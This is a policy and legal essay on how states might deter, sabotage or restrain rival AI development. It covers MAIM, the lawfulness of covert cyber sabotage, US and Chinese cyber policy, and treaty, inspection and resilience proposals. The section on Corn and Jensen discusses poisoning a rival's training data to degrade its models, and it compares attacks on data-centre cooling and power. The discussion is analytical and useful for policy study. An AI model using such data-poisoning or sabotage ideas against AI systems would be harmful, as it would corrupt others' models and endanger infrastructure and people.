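These probabilities are one researcher's guesses, and small changes to them greatly affect the result. If each step had an 80 per cent chance, the chance that MAIM works as forecast would be 51 per cent. The calculation is also a poor fit for deterrence, because its second step requires actual attacks, which a perfectly successful threat would make unnecessary. The last row still deserves more attention than the headline figure, because Delaney's estimates imply a two in five chance that the United States would refuse to give way if China seriously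 sabotaged American AI. Such a refusal might not lead to war, but it is the outcome in which war is most likely.

A forecast of what states will do does not settle what they should do. Delaney says the choice between MAIM and an American race depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much extra time would help researchers make superintelligence safe, and how much better or worse a future shared with China would be than one the United States dominated. Hendrycks and colleagues think a loss of control is likely under present safeguards, so they have reason to accept much danger to gain time. A government that was convinced by Fearon's argument and thought a loss of control unlikely would have very little reason to accept the same danger.

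## The case for limited covert sabotage, and whether it would be lawful

A government could see some advantage in slowing a rival's AI even if it had drawn no red line and did not believe in superintelligence. States already compete by spying on one another and withholding technology, and limited covert sabotage could look like an extension of that competition. The government would issue no threat, and the rival's engineers would never learn why their models were somewhat worse or later than they otherwise would have been.

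### Sabotage as ordinary competition

Two American law professors, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, have worked this idea out in detail. Corn was previously the chief lawyer at US Cyber Command, the military's hacking and network-defence force. In *“Attacking” Big Data*, Corn and Jensen (2023) ask how the United States might use cyber operations to impede China's AI development, and whether the law would allow it. They summarised that chapter in an essay for the *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, a series from the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US military academy at West Point.

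China has announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, and Corn and Jensen believe it is quickly closing the gap with the United States. AI systems need large, relevant and accurate data sets, and China's mass collection of data gives it at least one clear advantage. But data sets are vulnerable, and even small changes to them can alter how a system behaves. An attacker could hold China back without using force by poisoning its data, which means corrupting it so that the model learns the wrong things. Corn and Jensen say they are "not advocating" such operations, only arguing that the law leaves room for them.

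The premise about data is the weakest part of this argument. A surveillance state's records help with recognising faces and tracking people, but a frontier language model learns largely from text and code, much of it public. If Anthropic's accusations of distillation are right, several Chinese developers considered an American model's answers some of the best training material. The argument doesn't need the premise, though, because a saboteur can spoil plentiful data as well as scarce data if nobody notices. Without the premise, the case for sabotage rests on rivalry alone, and China could use it just as easily against American projects.

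Corn and Jensen also cite past cases of sabotage. In 1916 German agents blew up two million tons of war supplies at Black Tom, a depot in New York harbour, while the United States was still neutral. In the early 1980s, they write, the United States supplied the Soviet Union with doctored software that led to a pipeline disaster, though this account rests largely on one former official's memoir. These cases show that states commit sabotage in peacetime, but they are poor evidence that states consider it lawful. Germany denied responsibility for Black Tom for years, and a claims commission eventually found it liable. Customary international law develops from what states do in the belief that they have a right or a duty to do it, so operations that states deny contribute very little to it.

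Supporters of limited sabotage can assume less about AI than supporters of MAIM. Delaying a rival by a few months helps a competitor even if AI turns out to be merely an important industry. But a government that only wants to keep its companies ahead cannot claim that its survival is at stake, and it has no obvious point at which to stop.

### What secrecy gains and what it gives up

A developer that blames a software fault for a bad training run won't look for an intruder, so the attacker can use the same way in again. The developer's government has no reason to retaliate for an attack it doesn't know about. Even if officials find out, they can keep quiet and avoid public pressure to respond.

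A secret capability for sabotage cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it. But a government that proves it can spoil a training run also shows the victim which vulnerability to fix. So for each way into a rival's systems, the government has to choose between using it secretly and giving it up to demonstrate the capability.

A state can partly avoid the problem by boasting about its capabilities in general terms. The White House's *President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) puts adversaries "on notice" that America's cyber operators and tools are the best in the world, without describing any of the tools. Such a warning may make a rival more careful, but it doesn't meet MAIM's requirement that the rival know which AI project to stop.

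Routine sabotage would also interfere with MAIM, because a rival whose training runs had been failing mysteriously for years would not recognize another failure as a warning.

Secrecy does not make an unlawful act lawful, either. It only makes the act harder to prove.

### Three cases

The legal answer depends on what the saboteur actually does. Suppose that two states are at peace and that one of them secretly does one of three things to the other:

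- It tampers with a training run, so that the finished model is slightly worse than it should have been.
- It disables the cooling at a data centre, so that the chips overheat or shut down.
- It cuts the power to a data centre, knowing that a nearby hospital uses the same supply.

The table shows how the main rules probably apply, before any excuse such as self-defence.

| Rule | Degrading a training run | Disabling the cooling | Cutting power a hospital shares |
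|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on the use of force | Almost certainly no breach | Arguable, especially if equipment is destroyed | Breach if patients die or suffer serious harm |
| Ban on coercive intervention | Disputed | Arguable | Probably a breach |
| Sovereignty, as France reads it | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Sovereignty, as Britain reads it | No separate rule | No separate rule | No separate rule |
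| UN norm on critical infrastructure | Unlikely to apply | Depends on whether data centres count | Contrary to the norm |

### The ban on the use of force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. Corn and Jensen list the three exceptions: consent by the other state, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence against an actual or imminent armed attack.

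The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) is the usual guide to how the Charter's rules apply to cyber operations. An international group of legal experts wrote it at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The manual is not binding, but government lawyers take it seriously. Under its test, a cyber operation is a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a non-cyber operation that would count as one. The experts took the phrase "scale and effects" from the International Court of Justice's judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). They suggest asking, among other things, how severe the harm is and how quickly and directly it follows from the operation.

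Making a model slightly worse is far less destructive than a bombing. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to amount to a use of force, and few lawyers would disagree about a case this mild. The answer could change if the saboteur knew that the model would control something dangerous, such as medical equipment, and people died because it worked badly.

Disabling the cooling is harder to classify. If the chips shut themselves down safely and the operator restarts them within days, the attack resembles a long outage. If thousands of processors burn out, it has destroyed property, as arson would. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force because it broke machines, although Corn and Jensen note that no state has called it one. France goes further than most states. Its armed forces ministry said in 2019 that an operation with no physical effects might also count as a use of force.

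If sabotaging a power supply shared by a data centre and a hospital killed patients, their deaths would decide the legal question. The test depends mainly on effects, and these would have been easy to foresee, even if the saboteur said he was aiming only at the data centre and expected the hospital's generators to work.

Whether sabotage counts as a use of force affects how the victim may lawfully respond. Most states, following the International Court of Justice, reserve self-defence for "armed attacks", the gravest uses of force. The United States has long held that any unlawful use of force can justify it. Under the US view, if American sabotage of a Chinese cooling system amounted to unlawful force, China could lawfully respond with necessary and proportionate force. A scholar interviewed by the University of Virginia School of Law sees a related danger in extending the law of war to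 attacks on data. People who want to apply the law's limits on how states fight may also bring in its rules on when states may fight, which could allow a state to answer the loss of data with physical violence.

Article 2(4) also creates a difficulty for MAIM that covert sabotage avoids. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that declaring a readiness to use force is unlawful if using that force would be unlawful. A public threat to bomb data centres could therefore break the Charter even if no attack followed.

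### Coercive intervention

For acts that fall short of force, the main legal limit is the ban on intervention in another state's affairs. Corn and Jensen, again citing the International Court, write that a prohibited intervention must be coercive and must concern matters that international law leaves to each state, such as its choice of economic system or foreign policy. A national plan to lead the world in AI is surely such a matter, but it is less clear that one company's latest model is.

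Most of the disagreement is over coercion. Corn and Jensen look at the intended outcome, and think poisoning China's data might be coercive if the United States meant either to dictate China's actions or to deprive it of some protected prerogative. These two tests are different. Secret sabotage dictates nothing, because a government cannot change its policy in response to an operation it does not know about. If coercion means forcing a choice, secrecy helps keep sabotage lawful, whereas MAIM's open threats are meant to coerce.

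Covert sabotage is more likely to be unlawful under the second test. Suella Braverman, then Britain's attorney general, said in 2022 that coercion can include depriving a state of its freedom of control over matters that are its own to decide. A state can lose that control without knowing it, so even a degraded training run might be an unlawful intervention if it frustrated an important national programme, though a barely noticeable loss of quality probably would not be enough. Braverman gave energy supply and essential medical care as examples of areas where disruption could break the law, so the power cut could well be unlawful under Britain's approach too.

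### Whether sovereignty is a rule

States disagree about whether a cyber operation that is neither forcible nor coercive can break international law merely by violating another state's sovereignty.

Jeremy Wright, an earlier British attorney general, said in 2018 that no such rule exists for cyber activity. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, said similarly in 2020 that states had not done enough to establish a general ban on cyber operations in another country without its consent. France's 2019 paper, by contrast, says a foreign state breaches French sovereignty when it intrudes into French systems or produces any effect in France by digital means. China, too, has long insisted that sovereignty applies in cyberspace.

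The *Tallinn Manual* agrees with France that the rule exists but sets a higher threshold for violating it. Its experts agreed that a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage, and most thought a lasting loss of function could be enough. They could not agree about milder effects. Under their approach, the burnt-out chips and the power cut are violations, but it is unclear whether the slightly degraded model is one.

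Whether quiet sabotage is lawful depends more on the dispute over sovereignty than on any other. Corn and Jensen conclude that carefully designed operations below the level of force may avoid the ban on intervention and "would not otherwise be barred by international law". Their essay doesn't discuss sovereignty, which they take up in the full chapter. Their conclusion is compatible with the British view but not with the French one, under which the saboteur breaks the law by tampering with the system at all.

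### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

States have also made a political promise. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including Americans, Chinese and Russians, agreed that states should not breach their legal obligations by knowingly damaging critical infrastructure that serves the public, or impairing its use. The General Assembly then called on all states to be guided by the group's report.

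The norm against damaging critical infrastructure is voluntary, and it adds little law because it refers to existing obligations. It is useful mostly because breaking it can embarrass a state. Nobody could defend cutting a hospital's power under it. Data centres are less certain, because each state decides what it considers critical. But the White House strategy lists them as critical infrastructure alongside hospitals, water utilities and the energy grid, so American officials would find it awkward to call a Chinese data centre a legitimate target. Sabotaging a training run is easier to defend, because spoiling a model that nobody has yet used interrupts no public service.

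### Countermeasures

A state may sometimes break an obligation in order to stop another state from breaking one. Lawyers call this a countermeasure. It must respond to an unlawful act by the target state, stay proportionate to the injury, avoid force, and aim to make the target obey the law again.

Building a powerful AI system is normally lawful. Corn and Jensen conclude that in most cases China's AI research is not a prohibited intervention against the United States, and so does not justify countermeasures. If Chinese agents stole an American developer's model weights, the United States might seem to have a better legal ground for damaging the project that used them.

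Britain and America would find it hard to justify sabotage as a response to theft because of their view of sovereignty. International law has no general ban on espionage, so a state that denies that sovereignty is a binding rule will struggle to say which obligation the thieves broke. France could do so easily because it accepts the rule. Even then, the sabotage would have to press the thief to stop stealing or make good the loss, which is hard to do in secret. Sabotage that simply keeps a competitor behind would not qualify as a lawful response. If the thieves were working for a private company, the injured state would also have to show that their government was responsible for them.

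### Can fear of superintelligence count as self-defence?

Hendrycks and Khoja describe threats against a rival's bid for dominance as self-defence. This is hard to sustain as a legal claim, because Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and training a model is not an armed attack.

Many states accept that a state may defend itself before an attack begins. The classic source for this view is an American complaint about the *Caroline*, a steamer that British forces destroyed in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, insisted that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A project that might threaten the balance of power next year falls far short of that standard.

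Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts preferred a looser test, under which a state may act in its last window to defend itself effectively, even if the attack is not due at once. A supporter of sabotage could argue that if an intelligence recursion could give a rival an unbeatable weapon within months, the window might close when the recursion began, long before anyone used the weapon. But the experts' test also requires that the enemy has decided to attack and has, or is about to have, the means. They did not consider hostility and a dangerous capability enough by themselves. France likewise accepts action against an attack that is imminent and certain, and rejects preventive self-defence. Corn and Jensen, who are unusually sympathetic to sabotage for lawyers, find it "extremely unlikely" that China's AI development would amount to an imminent armed attack, and say this rules out self-defence.

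The nearest precedent also suggests that such sabotage would be unlawful. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, and said it was defending itself against a future bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter. States have not always been so strict since, and some would privately welcome a neighbour stopping a project that frightened them. Their approval would not change the Charter, however, and a rule that allowed force against any rival that might one day become too strong would remove most of Article 2(4)'s prohibition on force.

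A claim of self-defence would be stronger against a government that had announced a plan to disarm its rivals and was days from being able to do it. The response would still have to be necessary and proportionate. A state that could stop the project by disabling its cooling, for example, would have no good reason to cut power to a hospital.

A state that sabotages a rival's AI project because it fears an accident needs a different legal argument. The closest fit is the plea of necessity, which the chapter by Corn and Jensen also discusses. Under this plea, a state may break an obligation if that is the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger, and if doing so does not seriously harm an essential interest of the other state. Most lawyers think necessity cannot excuse the use of force, so it could cover milder sabotage at most.

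In 1997, the International Court of Justice ruled on Hungary's plea that necessity justified abandoning a dam project on the Danube. The judges said that even a distant peril could count as imminent if it was certain and inevitable, but they found Hungary's environmental fears too uncertain. Experts disagree about how likely a loss of control over AI is, so a state that cited this danger to justify sabotage would probably struggle to meet the same standard. The court would also ask whether the state had tried warning the other government.

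### What American policy says

The United States openly says it is willing to conduct offensive cyber operations, but it has not said in any recent published policy that it will use them to slow foreign AI development.

The White House promises in the March 2026 strategy to use offensive as well as defensive operations, to "erode" adversaries' capacity, and to respond outside cyberspace when it chooses. These adversaries are mainly those that hack Americans. On AI, the administration says it will secure American data centres and models and "frustrate the spread" of foreign AI platforms that censor or spy on their users. Frustrating the spread of a product is different from ruining its development, although officials could blur the distinction. The administration also boasts of supporting the operation against Iran's nuclear facilities, so it has no objection in principle to attacking a rival's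 technology programme.

The administration's cyber strategy is bold in tone, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Trump Administration’s Cyber Strategy* (2026) reports that each of its six pillars mirrors earlier government policy. In May the administration added offensive cyber operations to its plans against terrorism, according to Defense One's *Cyberattacks are now part of US counterterrorism strategy* (2026). By early September officials were previewing a new Pentagon cyber strategy that would emphasise offensive operations and AI, according to DiMolfetta's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026).

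Later that month, Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian official for cyber policy, said such operations give leaders options "below the level of armed conflict" before they turn to physical force (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). The military has had authority to run cyber operations as a traditional military activity since 2018, but Sutton said demand for them now far exceeds supply, so a campaign against foreign AI projects would have to compete with commanders' other requests.

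In August President Trump also brought private companies into the work. The White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) lets vetted American firms break into foreign systems, and even destroy them, under government control. The two officials who run the programme must approve each operation in writing. They may not approve one likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. Of the three cases, the hospital power cut would clearly exceed their authority, but slightly degrading a training run would not.

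The White House memorandum permits operations against foreign groups that commit cyber-enabled crime against Americans and are neither part of a foreign government nor wholly under its direction. Officials must assume that a group is independent of its government unless clear intelligence shows otherwise. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy its models. If prosecutors treated that as a cyber-enabled crime, the definition, read literally, could cover a commercial AI developer. Nothing in the memorandum suggests that its drafters intended this, and it requires every operation to comply with the country's international obligations. A government that wanted to reassure Beijing could still add a sentence ruling out this reading.

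### What Chinese policy says

China's public statements are more defensive in tone. Its 2019 defence white paper describes building up cyber defences to match the country's standing as a major cyber power. When the People's Liberation Army created a separate Cyberspace Force in April 2024, the defence ministry said its purpose was to protect the nation's cyber borders, detect and counter intrusions, and uphold cyber sovereignty. Neither statement claims a right to sabotage foreign AI projects or says much about what Chinese hackers may do abroad.

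The American specialists Ferren, Segal and Doshi take a harsher view of China's practice. Their September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report, *The Cyber Gap*, describes a sophisticated hacking apparatus that China built to gain leverage in peacetime and cause havoc in war. If they are right, Beijing's insistence on sovereignty restrains its hackers no more than Washington's legal advice restrains American ones. But their report is an outside assessment and does not show what Chinese leaders have authorised against AI developers.

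China also revised its National Defence Mobilisation Law sixteen days after Trump signed his memorandum, the first revision since 2010. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* presents the two measures as similar moves to draw civilians into cyber conflict. The comparison is loose, because the Chinese law covers mobilising civilians and civilian resources in general, while the American memorandum sets up a programme for hacking particular targets. A legislature rarely drafts and passes a revision in sixteen days, so the timing is not evidence that the memorandum led to the Chinese revision.

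## The case for restraint: resilience, reassurance and agreed limits

Opponents of sabotage disagree about whether AI development should slow down. Mazarr and several of his RAND colleagues would let it continue, with each state leaving its rivals' projects alone and preparing to withstand whatever those rivals build. Researchers at MIRI want governments to agree to stop the most dangerous work everywhere, and the institute's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, supports using force against a country that continued it anyway.

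### Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium

Mazarr expects gradual progress, so he worries less about one country suddenly overpowering the rest than about a growing number of separate emergencies. A terrorist group might use AI to design a pathogen, or an AI system might cause serious harm that nobody intended. Few of the deliberate attacks would come from another great power, and bombing a rival's data centres would do little to prevent them.

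His alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts, beginning with formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI development. Washington would make its promise official doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that made other countries fear subjugation. The two governments would also cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, also sees a common interest in preventing this, though he thinks inspectors would find it very hard to tell forbidden biology from useful research.

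Mazarr admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and many American officials still doubt that promise. A promise not to sabotage would be even harder to rely on, because a state could break it without anyone noticing. It might still give leaders a reason to turn down risky proposals from their own spies.

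Mazarr also wants better intelligence about foreign AI programmes, so that leaders know how far a rival has got and can trace an attack to its source. This could undermine a promise of restraint, since a rival that finds a spy may take him for a saboteur. His advice that the United States keep investing heavily enough never to fall decisively behind raises a similar problem, because Chinese officials may see that investment as an attempt to win even if Americans see it as insurance.

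Mazarr considers resilience most important. *Toward a Grand Strategy for AI Resilience* (RAND, 2026) defines it as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover. For AI projects, Mazarr envisions spreading out, hiding and defending facilities until no one could expect to destroy them all in a first strike. The rest of society would prepare to keep working through cyberattacks and other disasters. As nuclear powers do, the state would also keep enough ways to retaliate that no attacker could expect to escape the consequences.

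Mazarr concedes that his argument would weaken if a single, profound threshold appeared on the way to superintelligence, and that leaders who expect one may act rashly even if they are wrong.

### Riding out a rival's lead

In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack can survive it and still retaliate, so its commanders need not fire at the first alarm. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) apply similar thinking to AI. They advise the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons as those weapons evolve. A country that can survive its rival getting ahead has less reason to attack to prevent it.

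Frelinger and Mueller think the United States should give priority to avoiding disaster whatever course AI takes, and keep as many options open as it can. Their strategy therefore depends less than Mazarr's on a forecast of gradual progress. They do not offer it as a way to win the race or to slow it down.

They worry most about the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. In RAND's podcast about the strategy, *AGI Rideout* (2026), Frelinger says that countries become unpredictable when they act on expectations about the future, and that some of their fears are "self-induced".

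RAND's *Infinite Potential* provides some evidence that belief in a first-mover advantage can make risky policies more attractive. It reports on an exercise about how the United States should respond if China, rather than an American company, reached AGI first. Participants' views about a first-mover advantage affected how seriously they considered measures that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity tended to recommend action against China's AI progress. People in an exercise risk nothing, so real leaders might be more cautious. The result also doesn't show that belief in a first-mover advantage is mistaken.

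### Protection, punishment and reassurance

Mueller's three ways to avert attacks on AI projects, from his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, have different strengths and costs.

| Approach | Main strength | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the project | Does not depend on anyone believing a threat or a promise | The owner pays at once, and has many weak points to cover |
| Threaten to punish an attacker | Can use armed forces the state already has | Small attacks may not seem worth a war, and attackers may stay anonymous |
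| Reassure and reward rivals | Makes leaving the project alone more attractive | Suspicion fades slowly, and either side can withdraw the benefits |

Time spent on security is time a developer could have spent getting closer to AGI, and this sacrifice grows with the value of reaching AGI. Partial protection may also achieve little if an attacker can choose another way in. Mueller allows that a state might go further and strike first at its rival's means of attack. States could therefore return to sabotage as a form of self-protection, and risk starting the war they were trying to avoid.

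The threat of punishment works best against large, obvious attacks. Crippling America's AI industry by force would take more than a few strikes with low casualties, and few governments would attempt a larger attack on a nuclear power. Retaliating in kind would do less to deter a state that was already losing the race, since it might be willing to lose its own AI sector to destroy a rival's more valuable one. The defender would then have to threaten something worse than damage to the attacker's AI sector, and the attacker might not believe the threat.

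Mueller mentions that a state could make escalation seem more likely by placing its AI facilities near civilians. MAIM's proponents recommend building them away from civilians. Putting data centres in cities might make a rival hesitate to attack, but it would use the residents as hostages.

Reassurance is meant to prevent the sort of desperation that led Japan to start a disastrous war in 1941. The United States could be more open about its projects or develop some technology jointly with China. Even a project run by the United States and its allies might reassure Chinese leaders a little, if they thought the allies would restrain the Americans. Such offers work best when the benefits continue for as long as the other side behaves well, because a single large gift gives it no reason to keep doing so afterwards.

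Mueller thinks a state should combine these approaches, but some measures conflict. A government cannot protect its projects as fully as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce hostility while improving the rival's ability to attack. Backup facilities and better ways of identifying attackers cause fewer problems because they threaten nobody. Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate the military power that AGI would bring. This would be inexpensive but difficult, because the American government has much less influence on the discussion than companies trying to attract investors.

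The right combination also depends on what China wants. If Beijing would rather follow the Americans and copy them, as Mueller thinks possible, better American security might give it less reason to leave American work undamaged, because it could no longer copy that work. This suggests that a government should offer some reassurance as it tightens its security, not that it should tolerate theft.

### If the lead is decisive

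Resilience is much less useful if a rival's lead grows faster than defences can adapt. OpenAI gives the example of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, whose value as a nuclear deterrent depends on staying hard to find. If AI produced a century's worth of military science every decade, then before the last submarine first deployed, science would already be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. Governments have no experience of planning for change at that speed.

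In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) doubt that investment in defensive technology can keep up with offensive uses of AI, because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against.

Defenders of resilience have several replies. One is Fearon's argument that nuclear powers would remain very hard to conquer even if their submarines became easier to find. Another is that a country that stays close behind the leader can use its own AI to improve its defences, which is why Mazarr combines resilience with investment. A RAND analysis, which treats AI competition as five races, adds that resilience could become a strategic advantage if damaging AI incidents become more common. A leader that had neglected safety might then be badly hurt by its own technology.

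In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether winning the race would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to take control of everyone else. They also argue that even if such an advantage is possible, racing is against a state's interests because it makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, including preventive war.

These replies make a decisive lead seem less likely but can't rule it out, and a country that wrongly waited might not get a second chance. For a nuclear power, waiting still seems the better choice, since attacking a rival's AI could start the war that resilience is supposed to make unnecessary. A weaker state without nuclear allies would have a harder choice. Neither kind of state could rely on resilience against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

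### From rogue data centres to chip factories

MIRI's researchers think the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence soon is loss of control, which would probably mean human extinction. In a 2023 article for TIME, Yudkowsky called for an international moratorium on frontier AI development. MIRI quotes him as writing that participating countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not joined.

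The proposal assumes other countries would notice the rogue data centre in time. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* doubted this, and also thought Yudkowsky had not given officials the concrete evidence they would need before taking such a step. MIRI, too, says the proposal works only if outsiders can see and interrupt some stage of AI progress.

In its 2025 critique of MAIM, MIRI argues for a much earlier red line than the one Hendrycks had suggested, which was fully automated AI research. MIRI says that a state which waits for such research to start is reacting at the last possible moment, with little room for error. It would rather limit making advanced chips, or gathering enough of them in data centres to train a frontier model. These activities are easier to watch, and stopping them would leave more time to deal with mistakes. But the same chips run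 many harmless and useful systems, so the limits would delay benefits as well as dangers.

Barnett and Scher develop the idea into a two-stage plan. Governments would first build an "Off Switch", the legal, technical and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work on demand. They might later use it to impose a "Halt", a worldwide moratorium that could last decades while researchers learned how to proceed safely. Barnett and Scher think that even people who see no need for a halt should want the ability to impose one.

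They compare this plan with three other futures: an American government project to dominate AI, private development with little regulation, and a standoff like MAIM, in which states threaten each other with sabotage. Their table of risks is slightly simplified below.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lasting regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
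| American national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgements. The low risk of war under a halt assumes that governments have already agreed to it, and the risk would surely be higher if members had to bomb a country that refused. The threat of sabotage rates fairly well on loss of control because it would slow AI development. Barnett and Scher do not reject it completely, and they ask how states could move from a standoff based on such threats to an agreement with inspections.

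In November 2025 MIRI researchers followed this with a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the computing used to train a model, and would track AI chips to check that members comply.

Limits on hardware become less effective as algorithms improve. If better algorithms kept halving the computing needed about every eight months, a developer four years from now could match today's AI capabilities with one sixty-fourth of the computing. A limit that stopped a dangerous project now would therefore have to tighten until it covered equipment that many ordinary businesses own. The alternative, which the MIRI draft proposes, is to restrict research into better algorithms as well, but inspectors would find that far harder to check than the number of chips in a building.

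### Would a non-signatory see the difference?

Supporters of a treaty think it matters who makes the rules and who has to obey them, even though a missile does the same damage to a data centre whether a rival or a treaty organisation fires it. A saboteur acts on its own judgement, often secretly, and may gain from its rival's loss. Treaty members would announce the limit beforehand and keep to it themselves, so an oversized data centre would break the rules whether it was American or Chinese. Barnett and Scher list international legitimacy among the advantages of a coordinated halt.

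This is a good argument against a state that signed the treaty and then cheated, because it accepted the rules. But treaties do not generally bind states that never signed them, so the coalition would need the same legal excuse for bombing such a state as any other attacker. The coalition could ask the Security Council for approval, but any of the five permanent members could block it.

A non-signatory might also suspect the coalition's motives. India has long refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to everyone else. A halt on AI development would be easier to defend, since no country could continue, but it would preserve the lead of the countries with the best models and the most chips. A government that thought the danger of extinction was exaggerated would probably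 see an airstrike as an attempt by the leading countries to keep out newcomers.

The nuclear record offers little support for treaty enforcement either. Israel, which had not signed the non-proliferation treaty, bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor even though Iraq had signed and international inspectors had already visited the site. Israel was acting alone on its own fears, which is what supporters of an AI treaty say they want to avoid.

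A coalition could threaten a small state's only large data centre, but bombing data centres in the United States or China, the countries that matter most, would risk nuclear war. Both countries would therefore have to join the treaty willingly for it to work. MIRI recognises that threats may not be enough and suggests combining them with inducements, including credible promises to share the benefits of AI.

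### Inspections and the temptation to cheat

Even willing members would need to know that the others were complying. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, think limits on AI are likely to fail for this reason. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and it is built into so many other systems. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about a country's conventional forces, but to check an AI model properly, they might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how the armed forces use it. Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to decide that the risks of such openness outweigh the benefits of restraint.

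Rivals have refused inspections before. The Soviet Union resisted intrusive visits to its military sites for most of the Cold War, although it accepted them for some missiles in 1987. On AI, the United States and China have taken only more modest steps. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) identifies a possible foundation for cooperation in their November 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. That agreement includes no inspections, so it shows little about whether either country would accept them.

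MIRI's focus on hardware partly avoids the problem, because inspectors can count chips without reading any code. Vaynman and Volpe doubt that AI has a bottleneck that would make this effective, noting that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept producing competitive models despite American export controls. But the United States imposed those controls on China, which had strong reasons to get around them. A limit that both governments wanted to enforce could work better, especially while only a few companies can make the best chips. Inspectors would still have to find out what the chips were doing, and Barnett and Scher treat that as an unsolved research problem.

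Game theory shows why detection matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two states scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if they had held back. The simplest model in RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a single round between the United States and China, has a gloomier result. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but in equilibrium each side sabotages the other.

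Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the scores are wrong because they leave out the dangers of racing, which threaten the winner too. They accept that racing might make sense against an opponent who was certain to race, but they don't accept that any opponent is certain to do so. If each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, the main obstacle is mistrust, and inspections could do a lot to reduce it.

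States also deal with each other repeatedly, so they can punish cheating later. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states that first decide how closely to oversee their own AI industries. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, they choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat secretly. A government that doesn't know what its own companies are doing cannot prove to a rival that it is complying. RAND therefore recommends licences, audits and registers of computing power, along with ways to prove compliance without revealing secrets.

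In the model, cheating also becomes more tempting as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating gains a state 10 points, a rival has an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, and a detected cheat loses 2 points for every year left before AGI. With ten years left, the expected punishment is 16 points, which is more than the gain. With five years left, it is only 8, so the state benefits from cheating. Fear of catastrophe will restrain some cheats, but RAND finds that it does not stop a state whose aim is to reach AGI first. An agreement would therefore be weakest when its members most needed it, unless it included rewards or penalties that continued after AGI arrived.

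### An AI cartel

In response to the inspection problem, Vaynman and Volpe propose an agreement to keep military AI visibly different from civilian AI, rather than to limit AI itself. A small group of leading states and companies, which they call an "AI cartel", would make the agreement.

They take some encouragement from the history of rockets. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in much the same way. Later they put the missiles in hardened underground silos and kept the launchers above ground, which let observers tell them apart. AI will probably make many weapons harder to distinguish from civilian machines, but governments could counter this by requiring military systems to run on separate hardware or carry a digital watermark that inspectors could check. The cartel would audit its members' military systems and supply advanced military AI only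 to countries that accepted its standards.

Companies might join an agreement on limits for commercial reasons. Vaynman and Volpe describe how American chemical firms supported the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments are also big customers for AI and can refuse to buy from developers that ignore the rules.

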